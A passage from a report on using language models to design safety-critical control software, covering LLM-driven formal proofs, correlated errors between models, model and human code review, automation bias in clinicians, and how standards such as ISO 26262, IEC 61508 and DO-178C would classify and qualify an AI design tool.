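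FORGE then translates the Java into formal models for three tools:

| Tool | What it proves |
|---|---|
| Dafny | Each transition meets stated conditions before and after it |
| FDR4 | The controller never gets stuck or loops endlessly without responding |
| Isabelle | Every mode has an operation available, and operations preserve stated constraints |

When a proof fails, FORGE traces the failure to a location in the Java code and sends the model instructions for correcting it. In 15 runs, five per controller, the model produced code that passed all three tools within two or three rounds. In another 15 runs, the model received feedback only from the compiler and the earlier checks, and every run ended with code that failed at least one tool.

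None of 30 single attempts without feedback passed, but these failures don't show how many drafts were dangerous. All ten programs for the gas detector failed to compile, and all ten for the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word. In one case, Isabelle rejected a final mode because it had nothing left to do, although that mode was harmless in the Java code.

The successes need a similar qualification, because FORGE derives Dafny's conditions from the Java that the model wrote. The proofs therefore show that the program is consistent and does not get stuck, but they are weaker evidence that it does what the requirements intended. A separate check links each requirement to the code that implements it, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this finds missing implementations, not incorrect ones. A vessel controller could therefore pass this check even if its code for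 lost signals handled them incorrectly.

An early version also generated conditions that were just the word "true", which the tools accepted without proving anything. Wei and colleagues rewrote the templates and added an audit that checks for such empty conditions.

They describe the results as evidence towards certification, which would still require validated requirements, evidence about the development process, independence, configuration management, review of the assurance case and tool qualification. They have not yet proved that the translated models mean the same as the Java code. Until then, they want an assurance engineer to review the evidence before anyone relies on it.

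### Proofs for 123 software libraries

A much larger project avoided writing a new specification for each program. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and its partner Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) says the libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. OSS-Fuzz runs fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes.

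The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how researchers automatically converted a program's existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and how Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can only ever try a tiny fraction of them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

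The proofs apply to the compiled code, so they do not depend on the compiler translating the source correctly. At about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, they are far too long for a person to read, so a checking program verifies them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, which are particular ways of calling the libraries. They show that the program, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor with Linux, exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. They do not cover other ways of calling the libraries, larger inputs, or hardware that behaves differently from the model.

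The property is also the same for nearly every program, so nobody had to work out what each library was for. This helps explain how the project could cover so many programs, but it also makes the result less useful for the vessel, because a shutdown program can run without crashing and still never close the valve.

Another proof in the project is closer to what safety work needs, because it concerns what the program should do. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. A precise standard already existed for zlib, but engineers would have to write one for the vessel after analysing its hazards.

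### Whether cheap proof moves the risk

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proof suits language models particularly well because an invented step does no harm. A small checker, itself verified, rejects the step, and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would choose AI code with such a proof over handwritten code. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a formal-methods specialist's account of a one-person project, also found that machine verification had become essential for development at AI speed, but adds that AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce without, by itself, making them easier to trust.

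Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with both, but their example supports them. An Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software package and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, since writing a specification exposes hidden assumptions. They deny that the exercise proved the code correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification.

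The LessWrong post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* argues that a proof confines the remaining faults to mismatches between the specification and the world, and to side channels, such as information that leaks through a program's timing. Reviewers then have far fewer places to look. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system has been formally verified, because people use the term for very different things.

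Proof could "move the risk" to specifications by raising either the share or the number of incidents they cause. In HSE's incident figures, 44% of incidents were caused mainly by specification and 15% mainly by design and implementation. If proof had prevented all of the 15%, specification's share would have risen to about 52%, but the number of incidents it caused would have stayed the same. Easier proof would increase that number only if it changed how people work, for example if they let models write the specifications or dropped a plant test because the software was "proved".

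The main disagreement is therefore whether a specification is easier to get right than a program. For the vessel it probably is, because the corrected property fits on one line and a plant operator who knows no programming could review the ten-cell table. The advantage shrinks when a specification grows as long as the program it describes. Some requirements also cannot be expressed in the notation, and Wayne warns that a tool like TLA+ cannot verify those.

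### Specifications written by models

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs and Test* (2026) reports a small experiment in which seven master's students used a tool based on a language model to try to complete Dafny specifications for short programs, such as one that sorts a list. They succeeded in 18 of 21 attempts (85.7%). This is encouraging, but the programs came with tests that only a correct specification would satisfy, so someone had already worked out the right answers, which is the hard part for a new plant.

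Models do worse without such help. Wei and colleagues cite a benchmark, CLEVER, in which models solved about one of 161 problems that required a verified program from start to finish. The library proofs suggest that this figure is out of date, at least for proving. They are weaker evidence about writing specifications, because most of the specifications came from existing tests. *Specula* (2026), a system in which AI agents write and check specifications of system software unattended, still treats its agents as "often unreliable" and relies on the surrounding software to compensate.

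*SafeGen* (Tan, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts specifications for car chips from design and safety documents. The system runs a model on the same documents several times to make the results more consistent. Each time, the model lists the specifications and rates how complete its list is. A program then groups similar lists, finds the most consistent group and selects its highest-rated list. This should remove an odd result from a single run. But if the documents never mention a fault such as a broken wire, or the model overlooks it every time, the lists will agree with one another and all omit it.

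A team can look for such omissions by deliberately damaging a correct program. For the vessel, an engineer would delete the lines that count lost signals and run the proof again. The corrected property would fail, but the first property would still hold because it mentions only high readings, which shows that it doesn't protect against broken wires. The team would use the hazard analysis to choose what to damage, including the logic that keeps the valve closed after a restart.

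## Review by other models and by engineers

### The arithmetic of a second check

If 5% of a model's designs contain a dangerous fault and a reviewer misses 20% of faults, then 1% of designs (0.05 × 0.20) pass review with a dangerous fault. If the reviewer misses 60% of the faults that this model tends to make, 3% of designs pass with one.

A team can easily mismeasure a reviewer's miss rate by testing on the wrong mix of faults. A reviewer who catches every arithmetic slip but misses 80% of misread requirements will miss 20% of the faults in a test set where a quarter are misreadings and the rest are arithmetic slips. If three quarters of the drafting model's own faults are misreadings, the same reviewer will miss 60% of the model's faults. The test set should therefore consist of faults the drafting model made. It should also be large, because a reviewer who misses 10 of 50 faults could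 still have a true miss rate anywhere from about 11% to 33%.

A second reviewer helps only by catching faults that the first misses. This is why safety standards call for reviewers to be independent of the designers.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers had hoped to make software safer by running several separately written versions and taking the majority answer. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether 27 programs written separately by students would fail independently, and found that they often failed on the same inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, attribute this to shared readings of ambiguous specifications, similar design strategies and similar reasoning.

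A theory from the same period, by Eckhardt and Lee, explains how failures can coincide even when the authors never meet: some inputs are hard for everyone. Let *θ* be the chance that a draft gets a given requirement wrong. Two separate drafts both get it wrong with probability *θ*², and averaged over all requirements this is

(average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

Suppose a model always handles nine tenths of requirements correctly and gets each of the others wrong half the time. Its average failure rate is 5%, so if two drafts failed independently, both would get the same requirement wrong 0.25% of the time. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, ten times as high.

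Nogueira and colleagues measured how far this limits language models. They had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. One prompt gave only the task, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third asked for an unconventional solution. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem, and simulated majority votes. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. If the programs had failed independently, it would have reached roughly 0.95.

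The table shows the share of that possible gain that five-way voting achieved.

| What varied among the five programs | All the same | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 42% | 44% |

Changing the prompt hardly helped, even though one prompt asked for unusual solutions. An engineer who wants a second opinion on the vessel's shutdown logic should therefore ask a different model before trying a different prompt.

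Even different models failed on the same difficult inputs. On ordinary tests, 66% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, and on edge cases such as extreme values, 72% did. A broken sensor wire is this kind of edge case. Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but mostly because of the same mistake, which was using the overall size of a grid when the answer depended on its layout.

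No pair of models did better than the strongest model alone (0.97 against 0.98), which is a poor result for voting. A design team can instead have an engineer investigate every disagreement, so that only a mistake shared by all the programs goes unnoticed. The experiment left out the largest models of the time. On the other hand, contest problems are short and precisely worded, and Nogueira and colleagues expect independence to be harder to achieve in ordinary engineering.

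### Different models with the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

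The last result seems to conflict with the finding by Nogueira and colleagues that stronger models had more distinctive failures. The two studies measured different things, and the questions may also explain part of the difference. Once a model answers nearly all the easy questions correctly, its remaining errors are concentrated on questions that are misleading or have an incorrect answer key, and good models may well give the same answers to those. In any case, a team can't assume that two leading models have different blind spots just because different companies made them.

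Shared errors also distort scoring. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, any mistake that a model shared with the marking model counted as correct. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the marking model, especially those from the same company. For the same reason, a team that uses a strong model to count the faults in a weaker model's designs would get a fault rate that is too low.

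### Two checks that agreed on 932

Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes how a carefully built double check failed. The project compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit and counted how often they disagreed about whether an object was still in orbit. One program counted from the source files, and another, written in a different language, counted from a database built from those files. The project would publish only if the two counts matched. Both came to 932, but the correct figure was about 220.

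Both programs used the same list of status codes meaning "gone" and treated every other code as "in orbit". One catalogue closes a spacecraft's record when it docks with another spacecraft. For Gemini 8, that catalogue recorded the docking, and the other recorded the later landing. Both catalogues were right, but the programs counted a contradiction. Similarly, two separately written shutdown programs for the vessel would fail together if they shared a function that misread dead sensors.

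Rovai then showed the faulty code to three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and asked for a second way to compute the count. Of 75 programs, 72 returned 932. Asking for an "independent" check made no difference, and 13 of 15 trials still produced 932 when the prompt forbade shared code. When the prompt also contained the catalogue's own definitions of the codes, 29 of 30 programs repeated the error. One program contained a comment that an exploded object continues to exist as debris, but still grouped the codes in a way that led to the same miscount. Only one of the 75 would have exposed the fault, because it stopped and listed the unclassified codes.

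Rovai tested models from one company on one task and showed them the faulty code in every trial. No model received only the source documents. Even so, a team that wants an independent check should give the second model the specification and withhold the first design. Checking against the documents does not guarantee a correct result either. Rovai's own first correction, made after reading the definitions, gave 261 disagreements, 42 of which later turned out to be wrong as well.

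### Models as code reviewers

A reviewer only has to find what is wrong with an answer, not produce another one. The best measurements come from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each known to contain a fault. Human reviewers had caught half of these faults before the change went in and missed the other half, which were found later.

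Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, found 79.6% of the faults that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, counting only its first five comments on each change. Together, the reviewers and the model would have missed 18% of the faults, compared with 14% if their misses had been independent. People and models find some of the same faults hard to catch, but the overlap in this case was modest.

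These combined figures add up separate reviews, so they don't show how people and models perform as a team. They also leave out faults that nobody has found yet, which makes both kinds of reviewer look better than they are. Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained as critics caught more bugs than unaided people but also reported some that did not exist.

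The share of faults that models detected rose in about five months from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5. But detection was up to 25.5% lower on a company's private code. Only 23% of the faults there were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of the wider system, as does checking whether a vessel's inlet also carries coolant.

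The models opened the faulty file in 96% of runs but correctly identified the fault in only 56%, so most failures came after they had opened the right file. Only 8% of their steps ran any code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do. Models could similarly approve shutdown logic that ignores lost signals if a comment reads "lost signals count as votes".

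*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small experiment on code that is wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One planted fault made an aircraft due for maintenance only after it reached its limits for both flying hours and flight cycles, when either should have been enough. Nothing in the code shows which rule is right. Detection rates for models from three families ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much outside knowledge the fault involved.

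Reviewing a safety argument also takes a lot of outside knowledge. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) wrote formal review criteria into prompts and had four models, all now old, review safety cases and similar documents. The models found some real weaknesses but also made things up and gave comments too general to act on, so the researchers still wanted people to refine the reviews.

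### People checking a model's answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Most of the good recent experiments on it involve doctors, who judge a confident diagnosis on limited evidence. That task is at least similar to judging a model's hazard analysis.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025. Forty-four doctors with 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All could choose to consult advice from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors' reasoning scores were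 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment, and they put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 91%.

The other group received correct advice on all six cases, so part of the gap comes from help that the misled doctors did not get. To show that wrong advice does harm, a trial needs to compare it with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes such a comparison involving 223 health professionals. They were significantly less accurate with wrong advice than without any.

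Experience helps reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes, but even very experienced reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another medical review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A junior engineer who has seen a model produce ten sound designs may similarly miss a fault in the eleventh.

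Doctors also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Automation bias may also be weaker in everyday practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics in which doctors who had a chatbot's report wrote notes indistinguishable from those of doctors who had none. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the reports wholesale, but it does not show that they would have caught an error.

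There is less evidence on engineers and programmers, and it is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which a model's review comments drew expert developers' attention to minor problems. The developers found more of those, but no more of the serious faults, and saved no time. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, whose performance fell 19 percentage points when they used AI on a task beyond its abilities. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026), however, reports a pilot in which eight doctoral students repaired security faults slightly better with a model's help. With the model, 50% of their repairs passed the security tests, compared with 44% without it. Two repairs made without the model worked but left the program insecure, and none made with it did. With only 16 repairs in each group, these differences could easily be chance.

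*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it covers directly tested whether fluent, confident wording makes automation bias worse, though it seems obvious that it does. There is better evidence about answers that are hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a machine when its answer is harder to verify, and that the machine's explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increased trust in wrong answers. Since a long list of hazards is harder to verify than a short program, an engineer would be more likely to defer to a model on the list.

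None of these experiments varied the reviewers' workload. Workload probably still matters, because a team that uses a model to produce ten times as many designs with the same engineers has a tenth of the time to review each one. An engineer's signature on a design does not show how long the engineer spent reviewing it.

### Whether a fallible model still adds safety

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that researchers are wrong to judge models by their accuracy alone. The paper responds to a test of laboratory safety knowledge whose creators considered models unsafe to deploy because none scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Radpour points out that people also miss hazards, particularly when tired or used to a danger. If a person finds 80% of hazards, a model finds 70%, and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of the hazards.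 On this view, adding even a mediocre model cuts the share of missed hazards from 20% to 6%.

Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the misses are independent. In Yang and colleagues' data, the model's miss rate on faults that people had missed was about 1.3 times its average. Applying that factor to Radpour's example raises the combined miss rate from 6% to about 8%, which is still much lower than 20%.

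A more serious weakness is that the calculation assumes the person searches just as well with the model as without it. Suppose an engineer reads the model's list first and keeps all the hazards on it, which covers 70%. If the engineer then finds a fraction *q* of the rest, the total found is

0.7 + 0.3*q*.

An engineer working alone would have found 80% of the hazards. To match that after reading the model's list, the engineer must find at least one third of the hazards the model missed (*q* ≥ 1/3). If the engineer's misses were independent of the model's, the engineer working alone would have found about 80% of those hazards too. The model therefore does harm only if reading its list lowers that share from about 80% to less than one third.

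The mammogram study gives a rough idea of whether that could happen. If the engineer's detection fell in the same proportion as the very experienced readers' accuracy, *q* would be about 0.44 and the total would be 83%, slightly better than working alone. If it fell in the same proportion as the inexperienced readers' accuracy, *q* would be 0.20 and the total 76%, worse than working alone. The comparison is loose, since a wrong suggestion about an image differs from an omission in a list, but it suggests that the same model could help an expert and mislead a beginner.

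Radpour accepts that the most dangerous case is when people defer uncritically to a model's wrong output, but expects human and model errors to stay mostly uncorrelated if the model acts as an extra layer of checking. That seems right when the person has already reached a judgment, as the human reviewers in Yang and colleagues' data had, but is much less convincing when the person starts from the model's answer. In Radpour's most favourable example, the model raises a tired night-shift worker's detection rate from 50% to 85%, but of the people in Radpour's examples, this worker also seems the most likely to defer.

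### Review practices with some evidence behind them

The simplest way to protect the engineer's own judgment is to have the engineer analyse the hazards before seeing the model's list. Siddique compares different orders of work in a mathematical model in which an engineer alone finds 85% of safety issues and the AI alone finds 65%. If the engineer reviews the AI's analysis, the pair find 68%. If the engineer works first and then asks the AI what is missing, they find 90%. Siddique chose the parameters for illustration, and the 68% depends on the assumption that an AI-first workflow destroys about 90% of the engineer's ability to find what the AI missed. Under that assumption, starting with the AI does no harm only if the AI finds at least 84% of issues on its own. (Siddique gives 74%, but the paper's own formula yields 84%.)

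Nobody has yet measured these figures with safety engineers. The practice has indirect support from experiments, cited by Siddique, in which making people think before accepting a machine's advice significantly reduced over-reliance. It also requires little beyond the engineer's time, and the team can use the engineer's first list to estimate how many hazards both lists omit.

A randomised trial supports another remedy, which is to show users how accurate a model's advice is likely to be. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with deliberate errors in the advice on three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each piece of advice, based on the average accuracy rating from three models of different families.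 These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show which of the two additions helped.

An engineering team could have three other models rate every entry in a hazard analysis and mark the doubtful ones for closer attention. But if all the models share a misconception, they will rate a wrong entry as sound, and that rating may well make the engineer less careful. The ratings also cover only the hazards already listed, so they can't reveal a missing one.

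The prompt can make a moderate difference to reviews by models. Yang and colleagues' standard review prompt encouraged models to report only important findings. When they asked for comprehensive findings ranked by severity, GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate rose by about five percentage points at no extra cost. Opus 5, which already wrote longer reviews, hardly improved. Pooling three reviews from GPT-5.6 Sol raised detection by two to five points at more than three times the cost. Drawing the three reviews from different models did no better, which is a reason not to assume that variety among models is valuable in itself.

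Yang and colleagues also found that detection fell sharply as changes grew larger or mixed several kinds of file. Small changes are therefore easier to review, as well as more likely to be right. A model should draft the vessel's vote-counting and its reset logic as two separate changes, each with its own review.

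## What safety standards require of a design tool

A compiler could also put a fault into the vessel's shutdown logic. Safety standards already have rules for tools that can introduce faults, and the same rules apply to a language model that drafts the logic. A team can either check everything the tool produces or qualify the tool, which means assembling documented evidence that engineers can rely on its output without checking all of it. General-purpose models are so hard to qualify that teams using one have to check everything it produces, however good their system prompt is.

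### Tool confidence levels in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers road vehicles and would not govern a pressure vessel, but its procedure is easy to follow and suits any design tool:

1. The team records how it will use the tool. Bagnara, in *The Qualification of Software Tools*, lists the tool's identity, configuration, use case and operating environment, along with the highest ASIL involved.
2. The team decides the tool impact (TI). TI1 means that a malfunction could neither put an error into the safety-related product nor let one go undetected. Anything else is TI2.
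3. The team judges the tool error detection (TD), which Siemens describes as the confidence that a malfunction "will be prevented or detected". TD1 is high confidence, TD2 is medium, and TD3 covers all other cases.
4. The two results give a tool confidence level (TCL), as set out in Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?*:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

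A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, while one at TCL2 or TCL3 does. Siemens calls TCL1 a high level of confidence, but Bagnara calls it low. Bagnara means the confidence required in the tool itself, which is low when other steps will catch its mistakes.

### The vessel's logic with and without independent checks

Suppose that a model drafts the shutdown logic from a finished specification. Its impact is TI2, because a draft that ignores lost signals could leave the valve open. The confidence level therefore depends on error detection, and the team needs a check for each way the draft could be dangerous:

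| Possible fault in the draft | Check that should reveal it |
|---|---|
| Lost signals do not count as votes | Tests of all ten sensor combinations |
| A reset works while two votes remain | A proof that covers every sequence of inputs |
| A power cut cancels the shutdown | A power-cut test with the memory cleared |
| The valve closes too late | A timing test on the real controller and valve |
| The program contains a bypass | A script that rejects any other command to the valve |

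If someone other than the prompt's author sets the expected results, and every draft goes through all five checks, the team has a good argument for TD1. The model is then at TCL1 and needs no qualification. If the team only compiles the draft and runs tests that the same model wrote, it has little reason to expect to catch a dangerous fault. That is TD3, so the model is at TCL3 and needs qualification.

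Dropping one check can change the result. Without the power-cut test, the team can't claim high confidence about a fault that ordinary tests miss. The system prompt is weak grounds for TD1, even though it contains a rule that a restart must never cancel a shutdown, because the model that might malfunction also has to follow the rule. In the crash experiments with backend software, even strong models left some programs unsafe after being asked for crash safety. A prompt can still reduce the number of drafts that fail the checks.

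The standard doesn't specify what miss rate counts as high confidence (TD1) or medium confidence (TD2). Since human reviewers and models both miss a considerable share of faults, reading the draft without testing seems closer to TD2 than to TD1.

The level is also specific to a particular use of the tool, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* points out. A team that also has the model write tests must classify that use separately. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes a test for a function that converts a sensor signal into a temperature, but takes the expected temperature from that same function, so the test can never fail.

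### Tool classes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, which would govern the vessel, sorts development tools into three classes:

- T1 tools produce nothing that contributes, directly or indirectly, to the program that runs in the safety system. A text editor is an example.
- T2 tools test or verify the design, so they can miss a fault but cannot create one.
- T3 tools produce output that contributes directly or indirectly to the running program, as a compiler does.

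A model that drafts the shutdown logic is a T3 tool, and one that only writes tests is a T2 tool. For both classes, the standard requires documentation that clearly defines the tool's behaviour and an assessment of how the tool might fail. For T3, it also requires evidence that the tool behaves as documented. Without that evidence, it requires measures to control failures that the tool's faults could cause. A team using a general-purpose model would have to rely on those measures, which again means checking the output.

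The classes fit less well when a model drafts the specification. The standard's examples of T1, the class with the fewest demands, include requirements tools that cannot generate code, so a literal reading could put the model there. But a requirement that the model leaves out will probably be missing from the program too, and the standard's phrase "directly or indirectly" supports treating the model as T3. This is the safer reading because many incidents with control systems begin with an inadequate specification.

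### Verified output in aviation

In aviation, the standard for airborne software is DO-178C, and its companion DO-330 covers tools. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a team has to qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. The Forum, a user group of the two bodies that publish the standards, notes that most projects don't qualify their compiler, because testing the finished software verifies the compiler's output.

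When a tool does need qualification, the effort depends on the damage it could do and on the software's level, from A (failure could be catastrophic) down to D. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, explains the three criteria, and Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, shows how they lead to tool qualification levels (TQLs):

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
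|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, where its output also justifies skipping another process | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error only | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives, while a TQL-5 tool must meet only 14, none of which concern how the tool was developed. A model that looks for faults would therefore be much easier to qualify than one that writes code. The team would still have to state what the model must detect and show that it does.

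Verifying a tool's output instead of qualifying the tool can mean more testing. Pothon explains that a team with a qualified code generator may be able to claim credit for some of the required tests, whereas a team with an unqualified one has to run them all. A model can save time in writing the shutdown logic but not in testing it.

Part of the checking can be automatic. Pothon describes using a qualified tool to verify code written by an unqualified generator. If the team uses that tool only to verify source code, TQL-5 is enough even for level A. The checking tool must be unlikely to repeat the generator's errors, so the two can't share libraries, and even writing both in the same programming language may be a problem. The program's longest running time, memory use and rounding of numbers still need separate analysis.

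### Why a general-purpose model is hard to qualify

itemis' *Tool qualification* lists the four methods ISO 26262 offers for qualifying a tool: increased confidence from use, evaluation of the tool's development process, validation of the tool, and development in accordance with a safety standard. For a tool at TCL3 in an ASIL D project, ISO 26262 recommends the last two over the others.

- **Confidence from use.** The team shows that the tool has already done the same job reliably under similar conditions. Popular models have an enormous number of users, but few of them design shutdowns, and usage figures don't count dangerous faults.
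- **Evaluation of the development process.** The team would need the supplier's training records. Even these might not help much, because, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, developers arrive at a model's internal workings by experiment, and nobody understands them in detail.
- **Validation.** The team tests the tool against a description of what it should do. A compiler has one in the definition of its programming language. A general-purpose model accepts any text, and no document states the correct response to every request.
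- **Development to a safety standard.** The supplier would have had to build the model under such a standard from the start.

According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, DO-330 also requires qualification, at TQL-1 to TQL-4, of the tools that developers used to build or verify a tool, unless someone verified those tools' output. For a language model, this could include the programs that filtered its training text and the other models that graded its answers.

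Validation is harder still because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a correct answer in a test does not guarantee a correct one later. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety applications, says that probabilistic results don't really fit the predictability expected for qualification. It concludes that a human has to stay in the loop until the standard changes. Seres considers DO-330 qualification of language models "currently not feasible" and recommends that teams track everything a model generates and record whether someone has reviewed it. Seres works for a company that sells software for this kind of tracking, but the recommendation follows from the rule on verified output.

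A narrower task would be easier to validate. A team could limit the model to turning tables of sensor combinations into Structured Text and test it on many such tables. But 300 tests without a fault would only support a claim that the fault rate is below 1%. And if the team can specify the task completely, an ordinary program may be able to do it.

### A fixed prompt and a pinned version

A team can at least keep its configuration fixed by storing the system prompt under version control, recording the settings and pinning the model, which means always requesting the same dated version. This supplies much of what ISO 26262 requires at the planning stage. The team can then trace each draft to a known configuration, and its evidence from earlier drafts remains relevant. IEC 61508 requires a team to qualify each new version of a support tool. The team may reuse old evidence if the new version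 is unlikely to contain significant new faults, but this is hard to show for a new language model.

A fixed prompt also makes a draft easier to review. Fraunhofer IKS built its hazard identification tool around engineered prompts, checkpoints and standardised outputs because simple requests such as "list hazards" often produced results that were inconsistently structured and hard to trace to their inputs.

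A pinned model name does not guarantee unchanged behaviour. Claude Opus 5's results on the impossible engineering problems, for example, changed sharply between runs with the same prompt. The supplier of a hosted model could also change the computers or software that run it without telling customers, and suppliers retire old versions. A team that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers avoids most of these problems. With the right settings, the team can even get the same output every time from the same input, including any faults in that output.

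Keeping the prompt fixed doesn't ensure that the model follows it. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, built a coding assistant for the car-parts maker AUMOVIO. Its prompt for C code contained the full text of 57 coding rules and 37 architecture rules, with examples of code that followed and broke them. They tested the assistant on 574 functions. The best model for C, Qwen3-32B, averaged 1.22 coding-rule violations per function. The programs that counted violations only looked for patterns in the code's text and may have raised false alarms. Even so, the result falls far short of the evidence that qualification would require.

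### Independence of verifiers and assessors

Standards also specify who may do the checking. A verifier examines a particular piece of work, such as the shutdown program, while an assessor judges whether the project as a whole has achieved functional safety. IEC 61508 sets this minimum for assessors of a system's design:

| Level | Who must carry out the assessment |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An independent person |
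| SIL 2 | An independent person, or an independent department if the design is novel or complex |
| SIL 3 | An independent department, or an independent organisation if the design is novel or complex |
| SIL 4 | An independent organisation |

ISO 26262 has a similar scale. At ASIL D, the assessor must be independent in management, resources and release authority from the department responsible for the work. DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A software, and someone other than the developer must verify 30 of them. At level D, this applies to only two of 26 objectives. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) describes a level A project with separate teams for testing and documentation.

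These rules are about people and organisations, so a second language model cannot replace the independent person. It can help that person, but it is then a tool that might miss errors and needs its own classification.

Zinovyeva and colleagues tried to preserve some independence within their assistant. Most coding agents decide when to check their work, but this assistant also lets developers start the check themselves, on any code, because a model is a poor judge of whether its own code needs checking. Nine developers used the assistant for two weeks on active projects and reported using the check more than the functions for writing or editing code.

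However, the check used the same rules as the prompt. The generated C code scored better on it than code AUMOVIO's engineers had written and shipped, which Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute to the check's scoring criteria rather than to better code. A developer who runs the check is independent of the model, but the check would still miss any hazard the shared rules leave out.

### Adopted rules and drafts in 2025 and 2026

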